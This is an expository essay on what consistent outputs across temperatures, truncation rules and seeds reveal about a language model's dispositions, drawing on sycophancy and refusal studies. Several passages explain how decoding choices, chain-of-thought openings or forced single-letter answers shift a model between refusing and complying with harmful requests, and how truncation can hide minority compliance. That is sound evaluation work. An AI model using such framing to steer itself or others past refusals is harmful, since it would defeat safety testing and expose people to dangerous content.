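# What Stable Behavior Across Sampling Settings Shows About a Language Model

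## Sampling settings, stable behavior and dispositions

A language model generates text one piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, so anyone who tests a model needs to check whether a result would recur. A common check is to repeat the test under other *sampling settings*, which are the temperature, truncation rule, decoding method and random seed used to turn the probabilities into text. A model shows *sampling invariance* if it behaves the same way across these settings when given the same prompt, and *repeat consistency* if it behaves the same way across repeated runs at one setting. Evaluators who find either often conclude that the model is disposed to behave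 that way.

*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of sound judgment. Each item in the benchmark pairs a user's message with two replies, one that goes along with the user and one that reasons independently. The model must pick the reply with the stronger reasoning by outputting a single letter, A or B, and its accuracy is the share of items on which it makes the same choice as the human annotators. The main run used 75 items at a temperature of 0.1. An appendix on "policy stability" reports reruns of three models on the same items at 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, with every other generation parameter unchanged.

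| Model | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.00% | 94.67% | 81.33% |
| Mixtral 8×7B Instruct | 96.00% | 96.00% | 96.00% |
| Gemma 2 27B IT | 93.33% | 92.00% | 18.67% |

When the temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.0, GPT-4o and Gemma each lost one item and Mixtral lost none. At 2.0, Gemma got 14 of 75 items right. Pandey and colleagues attribute that drop to format, since the responses became incoherent and no longer consisted of one letter, which the scoring counts as a wrong answer. (Their text also puts GPT-4o "well below 50%" at this temperature, but their table gives 81.33%, or 61 items.) They credit Mixtral's steady accuracy to its instruction tuning, its architecture and "potential decoding constraints". Instruction tuning does not set Mixtral apart, because Gemma 2 27B IT is also instruction-tuned. Decoding constraints would explain the result very differently,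 by limiting how much the temperature setting could affect the output.

Mixtral made three errors at every temperature, but the types of error changed. At 0.5 and 1.0, one of the three fell under "emotional framing", a preference for reassurance over analysis. At 2.0, no errors fell under that category, and one fell under "hedged sycophancy", a preference for noncommittal agreement.

The prompt affects accuracy more than temperature does. At every temperature, the same system message told the model to correct a tendency to be too polite and too empathetic, and to choose the direct reply over the validating one. The 96% is therefore the accuracy of a model told to resist flattery. When Pandey and colleagues used a differently worded instruction, tailored to each model's typical errors, Gemma's accuracy fell from 93.33% to 61.33%. That is 24 fewer correct answers, compared with one fewer when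 the temperature doubled from 0.5 to 1.0.

Other evaluators draw narrower conclusions from similar results. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulates emotion spreading through a crowd. At temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.8, its 40 samples per condition agreed completely on facial expression, gesture and voice, while agreement on movement fell from 1.00 to 0.93. The paper concludes that the simulation does not need a finely tuned temperature. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared temperature 0 with the vendors' recommended settings in eleven models, found no statistically significant differences, and classed temperature as a "highly benign factor". The data support both conclusions, which are about temperature. A claim about the model's policy or character is broader, and whether the same data support it depends on what changing the temperature does.

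### From scores to text

The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the *logit*. The softmax formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities, with the temperature *T* as a divisor:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. A lower temperature stretches the differences between scores and concentrates probability on the most likely token, while a higher one shrinks them and flattens the distribution. The order of the tokens never changes. (*Control the Temperature* (2025) writes temperature as a multiplier, so high and low values have the opposite effects.) The decoder adds each token it picks to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the next position, so one different token early on can change the rest of a response.

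*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. It is commonly called temperature zero, although software has to handle it as a special case because the sampling formula divides by the temperature. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that even greedy runs sometimes differ slightly because of floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors.

Truncation rules, which discard unlikely tokens before sampling, fall between greedy decoding and sampling from the whole vocabulary. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) treats both temperature and truncation as transformations of one underlying distribution. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, so greedy decoding is top-k with k = 1, as *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) points out. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set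 of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p sets its threshold relative to the most probable token, so a value of 0.1 removes any token less than a tenth as probable as that one. After any of these cuts, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one and samples from them.

Suppose a model has only three candidate tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 5, 3 and 1, and the decoder applies temperature before truncation.

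| T | yes | no | maybe | Kept by top-k, k = 2 | Kept by top-p, p = 0.95 | Kept by min-p, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At T = 0.5, top-p and min-p leave only "yes", so this configuration counts as sampling but gives the same output as greedy decoding on every run. At T = 2, both let "maybe" back in. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, this second effect harms the output because, as *Min-k Sampling* (2026) observes, a flatter distribution makes top-p and min-p admit large numbers of low-quality tokens. Both effects depend on applying temperature before truncation. If truncation comes first, both rules apply to the T = 1 row whatever the temperature and always keep two tokens. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits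 of Truncation Sampling*, reports that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, truncates first by default. A statement such as "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.95" therefore does not fully specify how the decoder chose tokens.

The *seed* is the starting value of the pseudorandom number generator used to draw tokens. With the same seed, probabilities and software, the decoder picks the same tokens. The seed has no effect under greedy decoding. A new seed draws again from the same distribution, so sampling with ten seeds at one temperature gives an estimate of how concentrated that distribution is. Sampling at ten temperatures instead uses ten different distributions, all computed from the same logits by a known formula.

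La Rosa puts typical default temperatures at 0.6 to 1.0, so the highest setting in the Beacon check is twice the top of the usual range. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject categories. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of outputs that ran into the length limit or contained no answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of wrong answers did not rise. That fits the account of Gemma's collapse in Beacon. A sharp drop in score at high temperature is therefore poor evidence that the model's preference was weak, because the model may have stopped producing answers.

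A convenient measure of how much a distribution leaves open is *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

in bits. With two outcomes, say "refuse" and "comply", a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum. A 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits, a 99–1 split about 0.08, and a certain outcome has zero. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, where models picked travel destinations for different personas and departure airports, entropy rose with temperature in all six settings tested.

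*Post-training* and the *chat template* also stay the same in nearly every rerun. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, through example dialogues and feedback that rewards some responses over others. Post-training can also change how a model reacts to sampling settings. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are different post-trainings of one base model, and in La Rosa's test Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro while Llama lost 38. The chat template is the fixed set of markers and role labels that software wraps around a user's message, such as the markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns. Users rarely see it, but the model receives it as part of the prompt, and it can affect the answer just as the visible wording can.

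### Four ways of being the same

A claim that behavior stayed the same needs a level of description, and evaluators use at least four.

The strictest way to compare outputs is to check whether every token is identical. The next strictest is to compare only the label or final answer, such as "refused" or "B", which a parser or a judge (a model or person that labels outputs) extracts from the text. One can also compare meaning, by asking whether two responses give the same advice for the same reasons. The loosest comparison uses a rate over many prompts, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

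A user asks a model whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. In one run, the model advises against it because of the unpaid debt. In another, it advises against it because loans strain families, and suggests a gift instead. Both answers get the label "advises against", but their wording differs and their meaning only partly overlaps, since the second answer would apply equally to a brother who always pays his debts. An evaluator who records only the labels would report perfect stability and miss that the advice depends on a different view of the situation in each run.

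*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 prompts under several seeds and temperatures and used a judge to label the responses. More than half of the prompts received the same label in every configuration, although the wording of the responses could vary. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with flipped labels rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

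A rate can stay the same despite such flips. If a model refuses 30 of 100 prompts at one temperature and a different 30 at another, its refusal rate is unchanged but 60 labels have flipped. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) shows a mild version of this in simulated survey respondents. Averages and spreads stayed highly stable across three temperatures, while individual answers changed considerably more, though they remained strongly correlated between temperatures. This stability is useful for estimating a population average, but it does not prove that each simulated person has fixed opinions.

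Outputs that match at one level of this scale also match at the levels below it, but not necessarily at the levels above. Identical texts have identical meanings and should get identical labels, and identical labels on every prompt give an identical rate, but an identical rate doesn't guarantee identical labels on any single prompt. Entropy also depends on the level at which it is measured. A model that always refuses a request, but words the refusal a thousand different ways, has high entropy over texts and zero entropy over labels.

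### What a disposition is

In the standard philosophical account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a disposition has a *stimulus condition* and a *manifestation*. A fragile glass is disposed to shatter (the manifestation) when struck (the stimulus condition), even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. Calling a model "disposed to flatter" would then mean that it would flatter a user whose message invited flattery, even if no evaluator had tried that message.

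A glass wrapped in padding is a problem for the simple analysis, because it would survive a blow but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers call this disposition *masked*, meaning that it exists but something keeps it from showing. In a converse case from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a person who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever they hear it struck. This person is a *mimicker*, who produces the manifestation without the disposition. The system message in Beacon may mask a tendency toward flattery that would appear without the instruction, or it may have little effect because the model picks the better-reasoned reply anyway. Rerunning the test at another temperature cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the system message is present in every run.

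Some philosophers answer the puzzle by making the claim more specific. They say the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*, but not when struck in its packing. This phrasing is more useful for testing because it requires stating the conditions. In *On Ascribing Dispositions* (2007), Jansen gives the example of a bridge. Someone who calls a bridge stable usually means stable enough for the walkers or cars at hand, but an army officer who wants to march a company across in step needs to know whether it is stable under that use. Jansen adds that a disposition tied to one exact set of circumstances would predict very little, so prediction requires many such claims, covering the range of circumstances likely to arise.

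David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, where each case specifies everything causally relevant to the outcome. For a language model, those cases differ in the phrasing of the request, the order of the options, the system message and the earlier conversation, as well as in the random draw. Rerunning a prompt at five temperatures varies only the draw and the shape of the distribution it comes from, so it covers a small part of the cases, however many runs it includes. A known weakness of the proposal is that nobody has a principled way to measure proportions among infinitely many possible cases. Evaluators face a practical form of this problem when they decide which paraphrases to include in a test set.

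A disposition does not have to manifest every time its conditions hold. Jansen separates *surefire* dispositions, which always manifest under the right conditions, from *probabilistic* ones, which manifest with a certain probability. A uranium atom, for example, has a 50% probability of decaying within its half-life. If a model keeps refusing a borderline request on 30% of runs under the same conditions, it likewise has a disposition to refuse with probability 0.3. Variation between runs is then no evidence against the disposition. A single refusal or compliance is almost no evidence either way, so we can establish the rate only from a long series of runs.

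Greedy decoding hides this kind of disposition. If "comply" leads "refuse" by 70 to 30 on a one-token answer, greedy decoding returns "comply" every time. If a slight rewording of the prompt changes the split to 45 to 55, it returns "refuse" every time, and the record looks perfectly stable in both cases. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, notes that greedy decoding can make its own measurements look more stable than they are, because the uncertainty shows up instead as dependence on the prompt.

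A steady rate can also mislead, because it may reflect a mix of cases rather than a fixed probability in each one. Aspirin fails in a certain percentage of headaches. According to Jansen, this is because some patients lack the receptor the drug needs, so aspirin almost always works for some people and never for others. A refusal rate of 30% over 100 prompts is ambiguous in the same way, and repeated runs on each prompt resolve it. With ten runs per prompt, a model that refuses each prompt with 30% probability and a model that always refuses 30 of the prompts and never the other 70 would both refuse about 300 times in 1,000 runs. The first would refuse a typical prompt around three times, and its chance of refusing any given prompt all ten times is about six in a million. The second would refuse each prompt either ten times or not at all.

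Philosophers also disagree about what has the disposition. Charles Sanders Peirce, writing in 1910, held that a die's chance of showing a three or a six is a property of the die, something like a habit. Karl Popper assigned it to the entire set-up, including the way the die is thrown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* presents this as an important difference between two otherwise similar views, and it matters in practice for language models. A test directly measures Popper's kind of property, the behavior of a model together with its template, prompt and decoder. Evaluators usually want to report Peirce's kind, a property the model would keep in other set-ups. To infer that, they need evidence that the behavior persists when other parts of the set-up change, not only the sampling settings.

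Stability across those settings could also have causes other than a disposition that would carry over. The most likely token may be so much more probable than the next most likely that every decoder picks it. The settings may have had no effect, because the service ignored them or truncation had already removed the alternatives. The question may allow only one reasonable answer, or post-training may have left the model with little variety on any question. The chat template or the wording, which are identical in every run, may determine the answer. Real changes in behavior may also go undetected because the score is too close to its limit or the labels are too coarse.

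## How a gap in token probabilities makes every decoder agree

Sampling invariance arises most simply when one token leads its rivals by a wide margin. Take a question that the model answers with a single token, A or B, and let Δ be the *logit gap*, the raw score of the leading token minus the score of its rival. With two candidates, the softmax formula reduces to

$$p_{\text{lead}} = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_1/T}+e^{z_2/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

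The odds in favor of the leading token are then $e^{\Delta/T}$, or the odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. Halving the temperature squares the odds, and doubling it takes their square root.

| Logit gap Δ | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.953 | 0.818 |
| 6 | 0.999994 | 0.9975 | 0.953 |

With a gap of 6, the chance that ten runs at T = 1 all return the leading token is about 98%. With a gap of 1, it is about 4%.

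Truncation makes the agreement stronger. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only the leading token once its probability exceeds 0.9, so no randomness remains. With two options, this happens when the gap exceeds 2.2 times the temperature, as it does in five of the table's nine cells. Min-p with a threshold of 0.1 removes the other token in the same five cells.

### One measurement under many settings

For a one-token answer, every setting in a sweep is applied to the same logits. An evaluator who can read the two logits can therefore fill in a whole row of the table without sampling, and otherwise is estimating one number, Δ, from noisy draws.

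Suppose the model answers A in all of 20 runs at T = 0.5, all of 20 at T = 1 and all of 20 at T = 2. The runs at T = 2 show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of A at that temperature is above 86%, so the gap is above 3.6. The runs at T = 0.5 show only that the gap is above 0.9, and they add almost nothing because a gap of 3.6 already implies that A will appear in 99.9% of runs at T = 0.5.

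A temperature sweep on one prompt therefore repeats one measurement, and evaluators should not count it as several independent tests. Suppose one wording in five puts A far ahead for reasons unrelated to the trait under study. Five tests with independently chosen wordings would all give the misleading answer about once in 3,000 attempts, but five tests of one wording at different temperatures would all give it about one time in five, because the wording widens the gap at every temperature.

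The same arithmetic applies to Mixtral's constant 96% in the Beacon check. If temperature took effect and A and B were the only tokens with meaningful probability, a typical item needed a gap of about 8.6 to keep changed letters below one in 75 at T = 2. A confident model could have gaps that wide.

Several tokens can lead to the same label, which complicates the comparison. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) collected repeated answers to questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers, while compliant answers most often began with "The" (31%) or "To" (28%). Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.4 on one prompt, and "The" and "To" have 0.3 each. The model complies 60% of the time at T = 1 and 53% of the time at T = 0.5. Under greedy decoding it refuses every time, because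 "I" is the most probable token. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability, but it can change which label is more common, and lower temperatures favor the label whose probability is concentrated on fewer tokens.

### Why decoders discard unlikely tokens

The two-option formula leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which matters at high temperatures. If a leading token scores 15 points above each of 100,000 others, those others together have 3% of the probability at T = 1 and 98% at T = 2, although each one is still far less likely than the leader. This effect probably explains the incoherent answers that Gemma gave at T = 2 in Beacon.

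Truncation rules are a response to this long tail. In 2019, many systems generated open-ended text with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel and returns the most probable one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that decoders that try to maximize probability produce text that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. Sampling from the full distribution had a different problem, which was that it drew poor tokens from the distribution's "unreliable tail". The paper proposed top-p to cut off the tail while keeping the variety at the top. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later offered a theoretical reason for top-p's success. It proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability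 in the true distribution, which the model approximates.

Those are good reasons to truncate when the goal is readable text, but in a stability test the same cut can discard genuine minority answers along with the errors. If a model would comply with a harmful request on 8% of runs at T = 1, and a single token determines whether it complies, then under top-p 0.9 it will refuse every time and appear perfectly consistent.

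Min-p is a truncation rule with a reputation for promoting diversity, so an evaluator might include it in a sweep as a harder test. Nguyen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and claimed that it produces better and more diverse text than the usual samplers. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the evidence and disagreed. Participants in the original human evaluation had rated text from min-p, top-p and basic (temperature-only) sampling at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. The first versions of Nguyen and colleagues' paper left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of the total. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each alternative on quality and diversity at each temperature, using the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of the 12 tests. After a correction for the number of tests, its only significant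 advantage was in quality at a temperature of 3.

The inventors of min-p responded with a second human study, which they read as confirming their claims. Among other changes, they applied temperature before truncation instead of after it. Schaeffer and colleagues interpreted the new data as showing that min-p led only under conditions where its own quality and diversity scores were lower than under other conditions. They also tested the samplers on grade-school math problems, using 31 temperatures and up to six truncation values per sampler, and found that min-p had no general advantage in accuracy once each sampler had the same amount of tuning. The inventors objected to the prompt format, and in a rerun with the standard format, min-p came out ahead for 2 of 12 models.

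The reanalysis is hard to dismiss because it uses the inventors' own data, although finding no difference in ratings from 53 people does not prove that none exists. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda, et al., 2026) applies the result to stability tests in a related debate, arguing that if min-p was never shown to raise diversity, then similar answers under min-p are little evidence about whether other changes at generation time could make the answers more varied. At a fixed temperature, min-p can only remove tokens that basic sampling would have allowed, so any gain in variety has to come from the higher temperatures that it makes usable.

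### From one token to a whole text

Small chances of deviation add up over a long output. If the leading token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the greedy output exactly 13% of the time. If each step has only one alternative token, the chance of an exact match is 98% at temperature 0.5 and about five in a billion at temperature 2. The meaning may still be the same when the text differs, since many deviations replace a word with a synonym or add a comma.

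A model is much more certain about some tokens in a text than others. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, as it worked on competition mathematics at T = 1. About 51% of the tokens came from distributions with an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% from distributions above 0.672. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, as is usual in such code, a value below 0.01 means that the leading token had more than 99.8% of the probability, while 0.672 corresponds to roughly a 60–40 split between two tokens. Any ordinary decoder would therefore have picked the same token at about half of the positions.

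Long outputs also break the simple link between temperature and the probability of an answer. Temperature rescales the choice at each step separately. A decoder could instead rescale the probabilities of complete texts, by raising each one to a power α and normalizing once over all of them. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the equivalence of these two operations a common misconception and prove that it is false. The difference lies in the normalization. With α = 1/T, temperature sampling gives a text *x* the probability

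$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

where $Z_t$ is the sum of the powered probabilities of all tokens that could come at step *t*. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, the two methods agree only if the product of these sums is the same for every text. It usually isn't, because $Z_t$ is small wherever the next token is uncertain, and dividing by a small number favors texts that pass through uncertain steps.

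A two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the two possible continuations have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and after B they have 0.5 each. Sampling at T = 0.5 lowers the share of texts that begin with B from 0.4 to 0.308. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead lowers it to 0.213, because both texts that begin with B are individually unlikely.

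The two methods can prefer different openings. Karan and Du compare an opening that leads to one text with a probability of 0.40 and an opening that leads to two texts with a probability of 0.25 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favors the first opening, by 0.160 to 0.125. Low temperature favors the second, by 0.250 to 0.160, and greedy decoding always takes it. So the answer a model gives consistently at low temperature may not be its most probable one. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) report in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

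The choice of decoder can greatly affect a model's accuracy. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues measured 35.9% accuracy for the base model Qwen2.5-7B with standard sampling and 62.3% at a temperature of 0.25. The weights and prompts were the same, so the change of temperature alone raised accuracy by 26 points. A method that approximates the sharpening of whole texts reached 71.9%. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had already gone through post-training, the three figures were 42.9%, 45.3% and 49.7%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that approximations of this kind do not sample the intended distribution accurately on a realistic computing budget, so the third figure for each model describes a particular algorithm rather than exact sharpening.

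A sweep over long outputs therefore does more than repeat one measurement, because once a run picks a different token, its answer depends on logits that the other runs never produced. How much new information this adds depends on whether the different tokens lead to substantively different text.

### Branch points

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for *forking tokens*, single tokens whose replacement would lead to a very different outcome. They gave GPT-3.5 about 30 items from each of seven tasks and recorded one response to each item. At every position in that response, they substituted each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 completions from there. They used another model to extract the final answers, then plotted for each response how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from token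 to token. Finally, they used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in these curves.

| Task | Responses with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Multiple-choice math (AQuA) | 30% |
| Multi-step trivia (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 43% |
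| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |

In one trivia item, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. Through the first 33 tokens of the response, continuations most often ended in the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At the next token, greedy decoding selected Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and almost every continuation from there ended in her name. An evaluator who reran this item with greedy decoding would get the same wrong answer each time, even though sampling complete responses would show that the model's most common answer was correct.

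The 2024 paper concluded that the model's uncertainty was far more chaotic than its confident final answers suggested. Some of that apparent chaos was noise, because an estimate of a share near 50% from 30 samples has a standard error of 9 percentage points, enough to make a curve jump up and down even if nothing has changed. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions, taking 200 samples for each alternative at each position and generating 1.77 billion tokens in total. With that many samples, the curves were smooth almost everywhere and changed sharply at only a few forks. The remaining noise shrank with the square root of the sample size, as expected if the runs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The later study did not retest GPT-3.5, so it doesn't overturn the individual examples,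 but it suggests that most tokens make little difference to the answer.

Forks tend to occur where the model is uncertain. In the reasoning that Wang and colleagues collected, the tokens with the highest entropy were often words that change the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "since", while those with the lowest were often word endings and fragments of code or formulas. The researchers then set one temperature for the most uncertain fifth of tokens and another for the rest. Accuracy fell much more when they lowered the temperature for the uncertain tokens than when they lowered it for the rest. Raising the temperature for the rest could turn the output into nonsense.

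Entropy is still an imperfect guide. Zhou and colleagues resampled solutions to mathematics problems 16 times from each of several positions, some where entropy had just jumped and others where it had hardly risen. The ratio of distinct final answers to samples was 0.63 at the jumps and 0.47 elsewhere. The difference is in the expected direction, but the lower figure is still high, probably because solutions resampled from a position without a jump can still diverge at any later position where entropy jumps.

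These findings are a reason to check where runs diverge before counting them as separate evidence. If a hundred runs take the same branch at a fork and differ only in phrasing afterward, they all depend on the probability gap at that fork, and their variety makes the behavior look more thoroughly tested than it is.

### Behavior settled at the first token and behavior reached by reasoning

Refusal in an ordinary chat model is an extreme case. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) argue in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that such a model has to determine whether to refuse before it generates the first token of its response, because it has no room to deliberate first. If "I" is much more probable than the compliant openings, every decoder produces a refusal, and the rest of the text follows from that opening. The stability comes from the probability gap at the first token in that particular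 context.

A reasoning model generates a long chain of thought before it responds, and sampling can make that chain develop in many different ways. If the model refuses after 50 chains that raise different considerations, it has refused in 50 different contexts, most of which the evaluator did not write. A narrow lead at some early token could not have produced that agreement by itself. Stability across such chains is therefore better evidence of a tendency that would persist when the context changes, though all the chains share one prompt. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied agents that search for information in several steps and found that tasks with few distinct action sequences across 8,000 runs had more correct answers.

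This argument requires that the paths could have led to different outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested that with 1,946 harmful or borderline requests and four open reasoning models. For each request, they sampled five chains of thought and five responses from each chain, then scored how far each response complied. Responses varied much less within a chain than between chains, so the sampled reasoning did influence the outcome. For the requests that produced a refusal every time, the design cannot distinguish a decision made before the reasoning began from different lines of reasoning that all reached the same conclusion.

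In some cases the influence of the reasoning came almost entirely from its first sentence. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests on which the outcome depended strongly on the chain of reasoning, and reused opening sentences from a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For a request about identity theft, an opening in which the model was "trying to figure out how someone might" commit the crime led to an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1 over 15 runs. An opening that noted that someone "is asking me how to" commit it led to a score of 0. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome instead took shape gradually as the reasoning went on.

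Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found signs of the outcome even earlier, at the first token of thinking. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four reasoning models at that token to predict whether the final response would be a refusal. Given one response that refused and one that complied, the classifier ranked the refusal higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The token alone predicted almost nothing. Because the result compares different prompts, the classifier may partly detect how harmful a request looks, which would not prove that the outcome for any one prompt was already settled.

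Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought per prompt, cut each one off at several points and generated eight final responses from each cut. After only 20% of the thinking, responses from the same cut agreed about as closely as they would if 95% had one label and 5% had another, and agreement changed little with longer prefixes. Between 70% and 97% of prompts also kept the same majority label when the researchers turned thinking off. On those prompts, 50 chains of thought that end in refusal may add little to what the model would have done without them.

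Difficulty seems to affect how early a model settles on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of two large models. They could read the final answer early in the reasoning on easy recall questions, but found signs of genuine reasoning on hard multi-step questions. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not reproduce the early signal in a 7-billion-parameter model, but does not treat this as a contradiction because both the model and the method differed.

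An evaluator can check how much evidence a set of reasoning runs adds by resampling from partial chains. If the evaluator fixes only the first sentence and the continuations vary but end in the same behavior, many lines of reasoning lead to that behavior. If the first sentence already determines the outcome, the useful sample size is closer to the number of different openings than to the number of runs. If the model gives the same response without any reasoning, the runs may all reflect one large gap in token probabilities that was there at the end of the prompt.

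## Settings that have no effect, and randomness that remains at temperature zero

A temperature sweep can't measure the effect of temperature if the requested value never reaches the decoder. Evaluators usually test commercial models through an API, by sending a prompt and a list of settings to the provider's servers. The provider decides which settings to apply, and two of the largest providers no longer accept a temperature setting for their strongest models.

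Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. In 2025, Anthropic still let developers set temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. Any value other than the default began to return an error with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, according to a developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* The documentation for LiteLLM, a software library for calling many models, gives the same rule for temperature and top-p on Claude Fable 5.1.

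In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request unless its reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it responds, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so nobody outside the company can run a temperature sweep on them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a sweep covers only the model's behavior without reasoning, which may differ from its behavior with reasoning on. The same rule removes token log probabilities from the response, so an evaluator can't read the difference in probability between two answers directly and has to estimate it from repeated runs.

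### Settings that the service silently drops

Services that accept a sampling setting and then ignore it pose a greater risk than those that return an error, because the evaluator gets no warning. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers, does this for some models. According to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests to that model can include temperature, top-p or top-k and still succeed, but the parameters have no effect. OpenRouter treats Opus 4.7 the same way. An evaluator who requests temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 through OpenRouter therefore gets three sets of answers from the same distribution. They will differ only by sampling noise, even if the competing answers are close in probability.

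A sweep can also test the same setting twice by accident. According to OpenRouter's *Parameters* page, OpenRouter uses a temperature of 1.0 when a request doesn't specify one, so "the default" and "temperature 1" may be the same setting.

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on economics problems and found two that accepted unsupported temperature settings without an error. Akimitsu sent every request through OpenRouter at temperature zero and ran each version of each problem five times. OpenAI's own API rejects a temperature setting for GPT-5.5, but when Akimitsu requested 1.5 through OpenRouter, the model returned a normal answer without an error. DeepSeek states in its documentation for R1 that setting a temperature causes no error and has no effect. When Akimitsu sent R1 the same prompt twice at "temperature zero", the answers matched, but the derivations differed,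 and the reasoning varied in length by about 13%. DeepSeek's statement is much stronger evidence than this variation, which alone would be weak evidence because models that do apply a temperature of zero can also vary between runs.

In a pilot, R1 changed its final answer on about one problem in five. The "temperature zero" label therefore covers both models that decoded almost greedily and models that sampled at an undisclosed default. If reasoning models look less consistent than others in such data, the difference may come partly from the decoder. Akimitsu treats consistency as a measure of whatever randomness remains under the intended setting, and lists Claude models without thinking, with no versions named, among those that applied the temperature setting. Judging by OpenRouter's guides, that can't be true of Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 5.

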